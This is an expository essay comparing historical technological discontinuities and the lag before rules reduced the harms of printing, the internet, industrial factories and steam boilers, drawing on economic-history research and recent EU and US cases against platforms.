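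AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for inventions that broke suddenly with earlier progress, and measured each jump by how many years early the advance arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 today, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early. The investigation counted a jump of ten years or more as substantial and one of a hundred years or more as large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

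They examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. In many cases, the earlier data were too patchy to show what the trend had been. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends. This count still overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends in which they expected to find some.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German First World War gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

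This list includes neither the steam engine nor the factory motor, and several of the things on it changed very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and its owners never filled its holds. The size of its jump also depends on the assumed trend. Measured against steady exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was some 400 years early. But those warships had been growing along a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes then stalled, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

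Printing appears mainly to have sped up book production that was already growing. According to AI Impacts, the number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the invention of the press it was doubling every 43 years.

Nuclear weapons differ because the jump in explosive power was enormous and mattered immediately. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from roughly half to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear bombs were some 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

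Grace lists four things that might explain the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort. The American government then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and anything less produces no nuclear explosion. The AI Impacts case study gives most weight to the gap between nuclear and chemical energy, and doubts that the chain reaction itself was responsible for the jump.

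However, each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to build, compared with roughly $10,400 for a ton of TNT itself. The comparison is rough because it includes the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive in an ordinary one. Still, it suggests that an invention can be a leap by one measure without being an advance by another.

A sudden change may also be easy to foresee. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if its engines first bring it to about 7,000 knots. The first missile able to cross therefore had to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that anyone who had compared the progress of rockets and aircraft could have predicted this jump in speed. The Industrial Revolution, by contrast, was slow, but some of the best-informed people of the time did not expect it.

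### What the classical economists expected

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo published their main works between 1776 and 1820, and all three expected economic growth to end in what economists call a stationary state. As the historian E. A. Wrigley explained in an essay for VoxEU, they reasoned that production needs labour, capital and land, and that the supply of land is fixed. Land provided food, wool, leather, timber and the charcoal for smelting iron. To produce more, people had to farm worse land or work the existing land harder, and in either case each extra worker or pound of capital would eventually yield less, so growth would bring itself to a halt. Smith thought that in a country that had grown as rich as its land and trade allowed, both wages and profits would probably be very low. Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make that condition permanent.

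Malthus added that population, if nothing checks it, multiplies faster than the food supply can, so any gain in income would be temporary.

This was a sensible forecast. Earlier periods of industrial progress had ended in much the way the economists described, a point that Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* credits to Wrigley. Crafts's revised figures show that output per hour did not grow in the two decades around the publication of Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and was growing by only 0.3% a year when Ricardo published his *Principles* in 1817. Neither man could have foreseen the later rise in living standards by extending the trend of his own time.

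They were wrong about energy. Coal stores energy from plants that grew millions of years ago, so an economy that burns it can use more energy than its land yields each year. Wrigley calculated that producing Britain's mid-nineteenth-century iron output with charcoal would have required woodland covering the whole of Britain. Steam engines made coal a source of motion as well as heat, so it could do mechanical work that had previously depended mostly on muscle.

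The evidence for this was accumulating as the economists wrote. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales imply that coal supplied about half of all energy in 1700–09, 61% in the 1750s and 79% in 1800–09. Coal use per head had been doubling roughly every fifty years since Tudor times. The economists' country had already largely escaped the limit their theory assumed, but nobody had compiled these statistics for them.

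Wrigley writes that the classical economists were unaware of what the changes around them implied, but *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* argues that people who lived through such changes "could hardly help but be impressed" by them. These views are compatible, since a person can notice rapid change and still expect it to stop. According to Wrigley, only Karl Marx's generation fully appreciated that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising.

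The Industrial Revolution was a singularity in the broad sense, because a model that had described earlier economies well stopped working. It is harder to call it a prediction singularity, which requires that informed people could not have forecast the outcome even in outline. Malthus wrote his 1798 essay in reply to William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who both believed that human life could keep improving without any fixed limit. Educated people were therefore already debating the two main possibilities, and the economists backed the wrong one. But Godwin and Condorcet did not foresee coal-powered industry, and they based their optimism more on faith in reason than on evidence about production. The Industrial Revolution comes closer to a prediction singularity than the intercontinental missile does, but it falls short of the strict definition.

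### A singularity two centuries long

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi claimed that the Singularity has already happened. Besides a failed forecast, he cited the removal of old limits of distance and time, the fusion of people with machines, and the tendency of markets and bureaucracies to absorb more and more of the world. DeLong took up the idea in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”* (2017), observing that even in the oldest professions, the daily pattern of work would be almost unrecognisable to our ancestors.

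In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell extends the argument past Shalizi's end date of 1918. He describes a "Slow Singularity" that has been unfolding for more than two centuries, with mechanised factories, electrification, computers and now AI as successive stages.

Farrell borrows his account of markets and bureaucracies from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. No one can take in more than a small part of what happens in a large society, so people rely on markets and bureaucracies to process information for them. A baker needs to know the price of flour but not the state of every wheat field. An official sorts applicants into a few categories without knowing their lives. These systems bring enormous benefits, but they work by leaving out information, and they cannot care about a person whom a price or a category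 ruins. Nobody designed the whole or is in charge of it. On this view, people have lived for generations inside powerful, inhuman systems of the kind that others expect a future singularity to create.

The productivity record supports Farrell's dates better than Shalizi's. Productivity in American factories surged after 1918, and British output per hour grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 3.7% a year. But an open-ended process is harder to test. If every major invention since the first cotton mills belongs to one singularity, no later event could show that the singularity was over or had never happened.

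The Industrial Revolution was not a growth singularity, and Shalizi describes its growth only as exponential. It was only partly a prediction singularity. The classical economists did not foresee the rise in living standards, but Marx's contemporaries correctly expected output to keep growing. A transition that lasts two centuries gives people time to correct their forecasts along the way.

Loss of control is the most serious part of the case. Industrial society can hardly be reversed, because a country that gave up fossil fuels and every modern replacement for them could not feed or heat its present population. But people may still be able to influence how it develops. Farrell himself attributes the slow adoption of new technologies partly to political struggles over which changes should happen and who should benefit. If those struggles altered the outcome, people kept some control over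 industrial society, even though no single person or government ran it. To find out, we can check whether the rules people fought for reduced particular harms, such as long hours for children in textile mills.

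## Publishing rules after the printing press and the internet

Printing has the longest record for this kind of check, because rulers have regulated printers since the 1480s. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) counted 205 European cities with a press by 1500 and reported that book prices fell by two-thirds over those fifty years.

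Dittmar also found that cities with an early press grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. They had not grown significantly faster in the previous century, which suggests that printers had not simply picked cities that were about to boom. Dittmar then tested the effect using distance from Mainz. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast movable type, so presses spread outwards from there and distant cities were less likely to get one early. Distance from Mainz had no connection with growth before printing, so the presses probably explain its strong link with later growth. Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants could learn bookkeeping and currency conversion from printed manuals.

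The benefit is harder to see in wider figures. Economists have found no rise in income per person that they can trace to printing. In simple averages, the printing cities' lead in growth was 20 percentage points for 1500–1600 but only 7 for 1500–1800. The lead holds up better once Dittmar allows for city size, because printers favoured large cities, which tended to grow slowly. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) also emptied flourishing printing cities in Germany. Dittmar does not treat that as just bad luck, because the press had helped to spread the religious ideas people were fighting over.

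### Religious war and witch trials

After Martin Luther began his attack on the Catholic Church in 1517, printers spread it across Germany within a few years. Books were heavy and spoiled in the damp, and in the late 1500s a journey of 360 km added about 20% to their price. A Strasbourg printer who saw demand for a Wittenberg pamphlet therefore usually reprinted it himself, so closing one shop did little to stop the pamphlet from spreading. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, counted more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1450 and 1600. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities with more Protestant printing also changed their institutions more. Printing was one cause of the wars that followed, but princes were also fighting over church land and their independence from the emperor.

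The press also spread instructions for persecuting people. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published *Malleus maleficarum*, which described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy. It told town judges how to convict them with torture and hearsay, which courts normally restricted. People had believed in witchcraft for centuries, but trials had been sporadic. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

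Records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire show that about a quarter ever held a witch trial. The odds that a city would hold its first trial were about 30% higher when printers had issued nearly three editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years rather than one. Trials in nearby cities also raised the odds, as did trading links with well-connected cities. Magistrates seem to have learned the theory of witchcraft from books, then waited to see whether neighbouring cities would act on it.

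The evidence that neighbouring cities influenced trials is stronger than the evidence that the *Malleus* did. Cities close to where the book was printed were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones. The statistical link with the book therefore rests on timing, and something else that changed across the region in the same years could explain part of it. But only five of the nine cities that printed the book held any trials, so printers were not just responding to local demand for them. Individual cases also connect the book to the courts. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when weighing charges against residents, and the authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s.

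### Censors, guilds and courts

Church and state first tried to check texts before they were printed. In the mid-1480s the archbishop of Mainz required approval for books translated into German, and in 1515 a church council required prior approval for all new books in Catholic Europe. Emperor Charles V banned Luther's writings in 1521. In January 1535 the king of France banned all printing, under penalty of death, but suspended the order within weeks. From 1559 the popes issued an Index of forbidden books, which a librarian at Oxford later used to choose books to buy.

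Censorship worked fairly well in Spain and much of Italy, where church and state acted together. It failed in Germany because hundreds of princes and towns had their own courts, and a Protestant town would print what a Catholic one had banned. Censorship also depended on the censors' judgement, and the people with the authority to stop the *Malleus Maleficarum* approved of it. The book carried a papal bull and an endorsement from theologians at Cologne, a university that had held powers against heretical books since 1479.

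In 1557 Queen Mary chartered the Stationers' Company of London, a guild, and confined printing largely to its members. A member who entered a title in the company's register gained the sole right to print it. In return, the company searched workshops and seized illegal books, which gave the Crown inspectors with a commercial reason to find them. The system still needed the Star Chamber, the royal court that punished offenders. After Parliament abolished the court in 1641, the number of pamphlets rose sharply, and one London bookseller collected some 22,000 publications over the next two decades.

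Parliament soon restored licensing, which lasted partly because booksellers profited from it. Parliament let it lapse for good in 1695, partly because of objections in the House of Commons. Members objected less to censorship in principle than to the Stationers' monopoly, the licensers' fees and the searches of people's houses.

The booksellers then asked for a new kind of protection. The Statute of Anne (1710) gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights, the sole right to print it for 14 years, with another 14 if the author was still alive. Copyright has lasted because the person who loses money from an illegal copy has a reason to find the printer and sue, so no official has to read every book in advance.

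Libel law also acts after publication, by punishing false or damaging statements. Early libel law protected governments as much as victims. Truth was no defence against seditious libel, and judges left juries little to decide beyond whether the defendant had published the words. Libel law survived because people could revise it without dismantling it. Parliament let juries decide the whole question of guilt in 1792, and in 1843 it allowed truth as a defence in criminal cases if publication served the public.

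Scientists dealt with unreliable claims mainly through a norm of disclosing their work so that others could check it. The first two scientific journals appeared in Paris and London in 1665. Henry Oldenburg, editor of the London journal, *Philosophical Transactions*, published dated reports that could settle who had made a discovery first. Researchers who wanted the credit had to disclose what they had done. The Royal Society didn't set up a committee to judge papers until 1752, so even this success had no formal procedure for most of a century.

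### How long the response took

Nobody can give printing a single response lag, because its harms had different remedies.

| Harm | When people recognised it | Rule that reduced it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious conflict in the Holy Roman Empire | 1521, imperial ban on Luther's writings | 1555, Peace of Augsburg, which broke down in 1618; 1648, Peace of Westphalia | 34 years to a temporary settlement, 127 to a lasting one |
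| Witch trials in northern France | 1563, the physician Johann Weyer's printed attack on witch-hunting | 1624, compulsory appeal to the high court in Paris | 61 years |
| Unauthorised reprinting in England | 1695, end of licensing | 1710, Statute of Anne | 15 years |

The starting dates are debatable. In 1563 most educated people, unlike Weyer, thought the witches were the harm, so a stricter reading of "widely recognised" would shorten that lag. English booksellers had complained about piracy long before 1695, but until then the Stationers' register had given them a remedy.

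The two deadliest harms, the religious wars and the witch trials, ended without any successful rule for printers. The treaties of 1555 and 1648 settled which faiths rulers could establish, and the Paris court overturned witchcraft convictions that rested on weak evidence. People went on printing religious polemics and books about witches. Makrehchi's estimate of "decades" is about right for copyright but too short for the religious wars, where Europeans learned to tolerate printed argument more than to control it.

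### The internet since 1996

The internet made copying almost free, and American law took nearly the opposite approach to that of Tudor governments, which had held printers responsible because authors were hard to find. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a website is generally not liable as the publisher of what its users post, even if it removes some of it. Congress protected the company, even though it was easy to find, and left the author liable.

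Copyright owners got stronger protection because Section 230 does not cover copyright. A 1998 law protects websites from damages for users' copying only if they remove infringing material when its owner complains. Piracy continued anyway, and music piracy probably fell more because of cheap streaming than because of lawsuits. To that extent, the harm fell because buyers moved to a better product, rather than because of governance.

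The European Union (EU) relied more on regulators. Its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act.

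The Commission began using that power on a larger scale in 2026. In July it fined the shopping platform AliExpress €550 million, the third and largest penalty under the Act so far. Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine* that the company had judged its moderation by a single flattering measure, while unsafe toys and fake clothes stayed on sale for weeks after it was warned about them. Temu, a rival the Commission had fined €200 million, must now measure whether its precautions work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reported that the company had four months to produce an interim assessment. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok.

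A preliminary finding against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suggests that requiring companies to report risks does not always reduce them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements on the two platforms were shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. The risk stayed largely unchanged through the first four annual risk assessments that the law required Meta to write. Meta can still contest the finding, which came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its case.

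In the United States, plaintiffs have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over platform design and companies' own statements. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta replied that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. It appealed in July 2026. In August, a federal appeals court let some 2,400 similar suits proceed, but Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that it did so without deciding how far Section 230 reaches.

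Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion to settle claims by 47 states over social media addiction, and promised new child-safety measures (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about matters including data privacy and hate speech (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion (Scripps News, October 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

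The internet looks governable because courts and regulators can find the main companies, demand changes and impose penalties large enough to matter. But it is not yet governed, since there is still no good evidence that scams, misuse of data or harm to children have fallen as a result. If the response lag for misuse of personal data began with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, it has lasted eight years so far, which is short compared with the lag for printing. The settlement with the states may turn out to be the first rule that works, but nobody can know until researchers measure what happens to the children it is meant to protect.

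### What publishing rules depend on

Copyright and libel law work only if someone can find the publisher. Early printers needed heavy equipment, paper and a place to work, which made them hard to hide. In 1588 and 1589, Puritan critics of the bishops moved a secret press from house to house, but the authorities seized it within about a year. An English law of 1662 required printers to put their names on what they printed. An online scammer can create accounts in bulk and abandon them the same day. Advertiser verification, one of the remedies the European Commission suggested to Meta, would make advertisers identifiable, much as the 1662 law did for printers.

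A court must also have power over the publisher it has found. Dutch printers supplied France with books that French censors had banned, and until 1891 American firms could legally reprint British novels without paying. The EU has power over AliExpress, a Chinese-owned company, because the platform has 193 million users there (South China Morning Post, *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products*, 2026). It has much less power over a small foreign website that doesn't need European customers.

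These methods also need time, because they mostly act after the damage is done and improve through failure. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the Holy Roman Empire, but the survivors could still negotiate the treaty that ended it. Europe could take 127 years to find a lasting settlement only because the harm left functioning societies behind.

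## Factory laws and social insurance after industrialisation

Industrial machinery harmed people partly because its gains were shared very unevenly. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of England's industrial towns in 1845.

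In Allen's model, workers and machines are poor substitutes for each other. When inventions let each worker handle more machinery, extra workers add little until someone builds that machinery. Capital was therefore scarce, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners invested part of their profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for higher productivity to raise wages. The pause in wage growth vanished when Allen removed population growth from his simulation, because there were fewer new workers to equip. His model contains no factory laws, unions or votes, so if it is right, wages would have recovered without them.

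The 12% figure comes from Charles Feinstein's wage index. Gregory Clark used the pay of building workers instead in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005). He argued in several works that wages had grown faster than Feinstein thought and output more slowly, so that workers gained more than owners. Much of the disagreement is about consumer prices. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen built a new price index from the best parts of both men's work, which was much closer to Feinstein's.

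*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects Allen's output figure and compares the rival wage estimates, including one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

| Measure | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
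| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Wages lagged behind output in every series except Clark's, and the gap ranges from 4 to 27 percentage points. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series. He doubts that factory owners grew rich at their workers' expense. Manufactured goods became cheaper relative to what workers bought, so employers could spend a steady share of their income on wages even though those wages bought little more than before. By his estimate, labour's share of national income was 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. The share going to profits rose mainly because the share going to landowners fell.

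Averages also hide what happened to the handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how machines first helped them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, and the plentiful, cheap yarn created well-paid work for weavers. According to Crafts, their pay peaked at 23 shillings a week in 1805 and had fallen to 6 shillings and 3 pence by 1830.

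The power loom eventually destroyed handloom weaving, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. But Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, when much of the fall in weavers' pay had already happened. Weaving was easy to learn, so overcrowding in the trade probably explains a good part of the early decline in pay. David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, and withdrew that opinion in print two years later.

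### The machine-breakers

Workers had few lawful ways to object. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and laws of 1799 and 1800 banned trade unions. When weavers asked for a legal minimum wage in 1808, the House of Commons refused.

In 1811, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Knitters had used most of these types of frame for generations. The Luddites objected to employers who used them to make shoddy stockings with untrained, badly paid labour. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where cloth finishers attacked machines that were replacing them, and to Lancashire, where Luddites attacked power looms. In 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking frames a capital crime. The Commons also passed a bill that year to regulate the knitting trade, but the Lords rejected it. The authorities in York hanged 17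 men in January 1813, and sporadic attacks continued until 1816.

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separated grain from the harvested crop. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. The protests, in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing, spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest. Judges passed 252 death sentences, and the government carried out 19 of them.

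A poor harvest and news of revolution in France also contributed to the unrest. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (*Rage against the Machines*, 2020) located them through farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of parishes without one.

This comparison alone could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but they had not had more unrest before then, which is good evidence that the machines caused unrest.

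The size of the effect is less certain. The soil comparison implies more than six extra riots for every known machine, which would add up to more riots than took place. Each known machine probably stands for several that nobody advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, where labourers who lost their winter work could more easily find another job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers once kept a cow or a few sheep.

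The Luddites did not stop the mechanisation of textiles. Farm labourers who broke machines had more success, since many farmers raised wages and delayed replacing the machines. Fear of further unrest also helped pass the Reform Act of 1832, although the Act gave few workers the vote.

### Why the first factory acts failed

Parliament had begun regulating factories in 1802, after outbreaks of fever in cotton mills alarmed doctors in Manchester. Many early mills stood beside remote rivers and relied on pauper children, who worked as apprentices for food and lodging. According to the Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878*, the first act limited apprentices to 12 hours' work a day, banned night work, and required owners to whitewash their mills twice a year. Local magistrates had to enforce it by appointing unpaid visitors.

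The historian Joanna Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, describes how this system broke down. Many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments declined and the visitors rarely reported. Owners had to register their mills with the magistrates, but fewer and fewer did. Sir Robert Peel, the mill owner who had promoted the act, was one of the few who kept registering.

The law also became outdated as steam engines allowed owners to build mills in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents and were not apprentices. A second act, in 1819, covered all children in cotton mills. It set a minimum age of nine and limited those under 16 to 12 hours of work a day, but again left enforcement to magistrates. A family that complained risked losing the child's job, and nobody else had much reason to look for violations.

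Public inquiries gradually made the harm harder to deny. In 1819 a House of Lords committee documented how badly magistrates had enforced the first act. In 1832 a Commons committee under the Tory politician Michael Sadler heard workers describe beatings, crippled limbs and workdays of 14 hours or more. Mill owners called the evidence one-sided, and the government sent a royal commission to the factory towns to check it. The commissioners were friendlier to the owners, but they also concluded that young children needed protection.

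The Factory Act of 1833 followed within months and applied to most textile mills. The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* gives its main rules:

- Mills could not employ children under nine.
- Children aged 9 to 13 could work at most nine hours a day and had to have two hours of schooling.
- Those aged 13 to 18 could work at most 12 hours a day.
- Four inspectors would enforce the law.

The inspectors drew salaries and, according to the UK Parliament website, answered to the Home Office and could impose penalties. They did not depend on the goodwill of local magistrates, some of whom owned mills or socialised with mill owners.

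Four inspectors could not watch some 3,000 mills. They struggled to prove a child's age, because England had no national register of births until 1837. Mills also kept their machinery running for the adults after the children's legal hours ended. The economic history *The Industrial Revolution* notes that inspectors therefore found it practically impossible to check how long any one child had worked. But the inspectors had to report regularly to the Home Office, so ministers and Parliament learned how owners were evading the law.

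Later acts closed some of these gaps. In 1844 Parliament cut children's working day to six and a half hours and limited women's to 12. In 1847 it set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers, but some owners employed them in relays, which again made individual hours hard to check. In 1850 Parliament fixed the times of day between which women and teenagers could work, and three years later it did the same for children. An inspector could then prove a violation by finding them at a machine in the evening. No law limited men's hours, but many mills could not run without women and children, so men often went home earlier too.

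In the inspectors' returns cited by the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, children under 13 made up 13.4% of textile workers in 1835 and 4.7% in 1838. She finds it fairly convincing that small fines and lax enforcement did little to deter employers. But the act probably caused much of this fall. Some of the missing children were surely still working and passing for 13. Other historians credit heavier machinery or rising family incomes for the decline of child labour, but those changes were slow and can hardly explain a fall of nearly two-thirds in three years.

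The share climbed back to 10.4% by 1869. The 1844 act had lowered the minimum age to eight in return for the shorter day, which made young children easier to employ in half-day shifts. The law therefore reduced children's hours more lastingly than the number of children at work.

### Votes, unions and insurance

Factory laws could shorten the working day but not replace the wages of someone who was ill or out of work. Replacing wages took money, and Parliament provided little until workers had more political power. It lifted the ban on unions in 1824 but gave their funds secure legal protection only in 1871. Reform acts in 1867 and 1884 gave most working men the vote, first in the towns and then in the countryside, and both main parties began to compete for their support. From 1897, employers in dangerous trades had to compensate injured workers even when nobody could prove the employer was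 at fault. In 1906, 29 Labour members entered the Commons.

The National Insurance Act of 1911 spread the cost of illness across most of the workforce. Each week a male worker paid fourpence, his employer threepence and the state twopence. A man too ill to work received ten shillings (120 pence) a week, so the combined contributions for about 13 workers covered one worker's benefit, excluding the cost of doctors. Officials could estimate how many workers would fall ill in a year, even though no worker could know whether he would be one of them. A second part of the act insured about 2.25 million workers against unemployment in trades with irregular work, such as building and shipbuilding.

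### Financial crashes or a shift in power

Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012) offers a general theory of when such institutions appear. She counts five technological revolutions since 1771. In the first two or three decades of each, investors pour money into the new technology, governments stand back and inequality grows. Then the bubble bursts, and the recession and public anger push governments into building new institutions. In the "golden age" that follows, the benefits reach most people. She dates the turning points to 1793–97, 1848–50, 1890–95 and the years after 1929, with another beginning in 2007.

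Her theory fits the United States in the 1930s well, since Congress created unemployment insurance and old-age pensions six years after the crash of 1929. It fits British labour law badly. Parliament banned unions after the panic of 1793. It passed the Factory Act 15 years before the railway panic of 1848, at a stage when, according to her theory, governments stand back. It passed the ten-hour law a year before that panic. The 1850 law fixing working hours does fall within a turning point, but the insurance act came during a golden age, 16 years after the preceding crisis.

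Perez might reply that her theory is mainly about finance and economic growth, but then it cannot explain how factories became governable. The theory is also hard to refute, because in it, a turning point lasts until governments act. In 2012 she thought the world was at such a point. In a later Project Syndicate article, she wrote that the world had the technologies for a golden age but not the politics.

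Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from technology only if it creates new tasks for people as well as replacing old ones, and only if workers have enough power to claim a share. The first condition fits the dates of the wage recovery, because railways brought new kinds of work from the 1830s and such work became widespread after about 1850. But Allen's account of capital catching up fits those dates equally well. A shift in power cannot have started the recovery, since wages were already rising in the 1840s, before most workers had votes or secure unions.

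Workers' power explains the laws better than it explains wages, although the 1833 act was passed by a Parliament that workers had not elected. Many of its landowning members had no stake in the mills, and crowds in the northern towns were demanding a ten-hour day. The insurance act supports Acemoglu and Johnson's argument most clearly, because it followed the extension of the vote and the arrival of the Labour Party. But Germany had introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, while its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was suppressing the socialist party. Rulers may pass such laws because they fear that workers will gain power.

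These dates support only part of Makrehchi's claim about new institutions. Inspectors and insurance reduced specific industrial harms, but the long stagnation of wages seems to have ended mostly for other reasons.

### Who bore the cost of the delay

Parliament recognised the harm to children in cotton mills in an act of 1802, but it did not pass an effective rule until its third act, in 1833, 31 years later.

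No regulation ever relieved the handloom weavers' poverty. Parliament investigated it in the 1830s and again rejected a minimum wage, and the problem ended only as weavers died or found other work. Textile workers did not get state unemployment insurance until 1920, 112 years after the Commons turned down the weavers' first request. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an estimate by Joel Mokyr and colleagues that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect higher productivity.

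Industrialisation also harmed people outside Britain, who had even less say in it. Indian spinners had once made the world's best cotton yarn, but they and India's weavers lost much of their market to Lancashire's mills. They had no vote in the Parliament that ruled them, and the colonial government kept duties on British cloth low. India's first factory act came in 1881, nearly half a century after Britain's first effective one, and set a minimum working age of seven. Lancashire manufacturers had lobbied for it in order to raise costs for their competitors in Bombay. By the late 1820s, enslaved people in the American South were growing most of the cotton that British mills spun, and no British factory law protected them.

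## Inspection, insurance and engineering codes after boiler explosions

Boiler explosions killed people instantly and left wreckage that engineers could examine, whereas the long hours that factory inspectors tried to shorten wore children down over years. In the United States, repeated explosions led to a system of safety rules that took about ninety years to develop and had five parts: a cause that engineers could reproduce, an inspector with the power to refuse approval, a record of failures, an insurer who paid for mistakes, and a tested standard. Americans acquired these parts slowly, so their history also shows what happened when one was missing.

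### Why boilers burst

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel of water over a fire. Steam pushes outwards on the shell, which tears if the metal is too thin, rusty or overheated. The water inside is well above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under pressure. When the shell tears, the pressure drops and some of the water turns at once to steam, which takes up more than a thousand times as much space.

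On early steamboats, the main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did, but crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time. As the water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened, which is why most explosions happened at or near docks.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that 3,270 people died in boiler explosions between 1816 and 1848. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, counts 230 steamboats that blew up over about the same period, 185 of them on western rivers such as the Ohio and the Mississippi.

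Engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought the water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. In 1830 the Treasury gave $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, to investigate. This was the first federal money for private research.

The Institute's team built a small glass boiler to watch the water and found no sign of the hydrogen reaction. According to another theory, water squirted into overheated steam would flash into vapour and burst the boiler, but in their tests it lowered the pressure. They also blew up boilers in a quarry by raising the pressure gradually, which proved that an explosion needed no sudden surge. If ordinary pressure could burst a weak shell, an inspector could find many dangerous boilers in advance by testing their strength.

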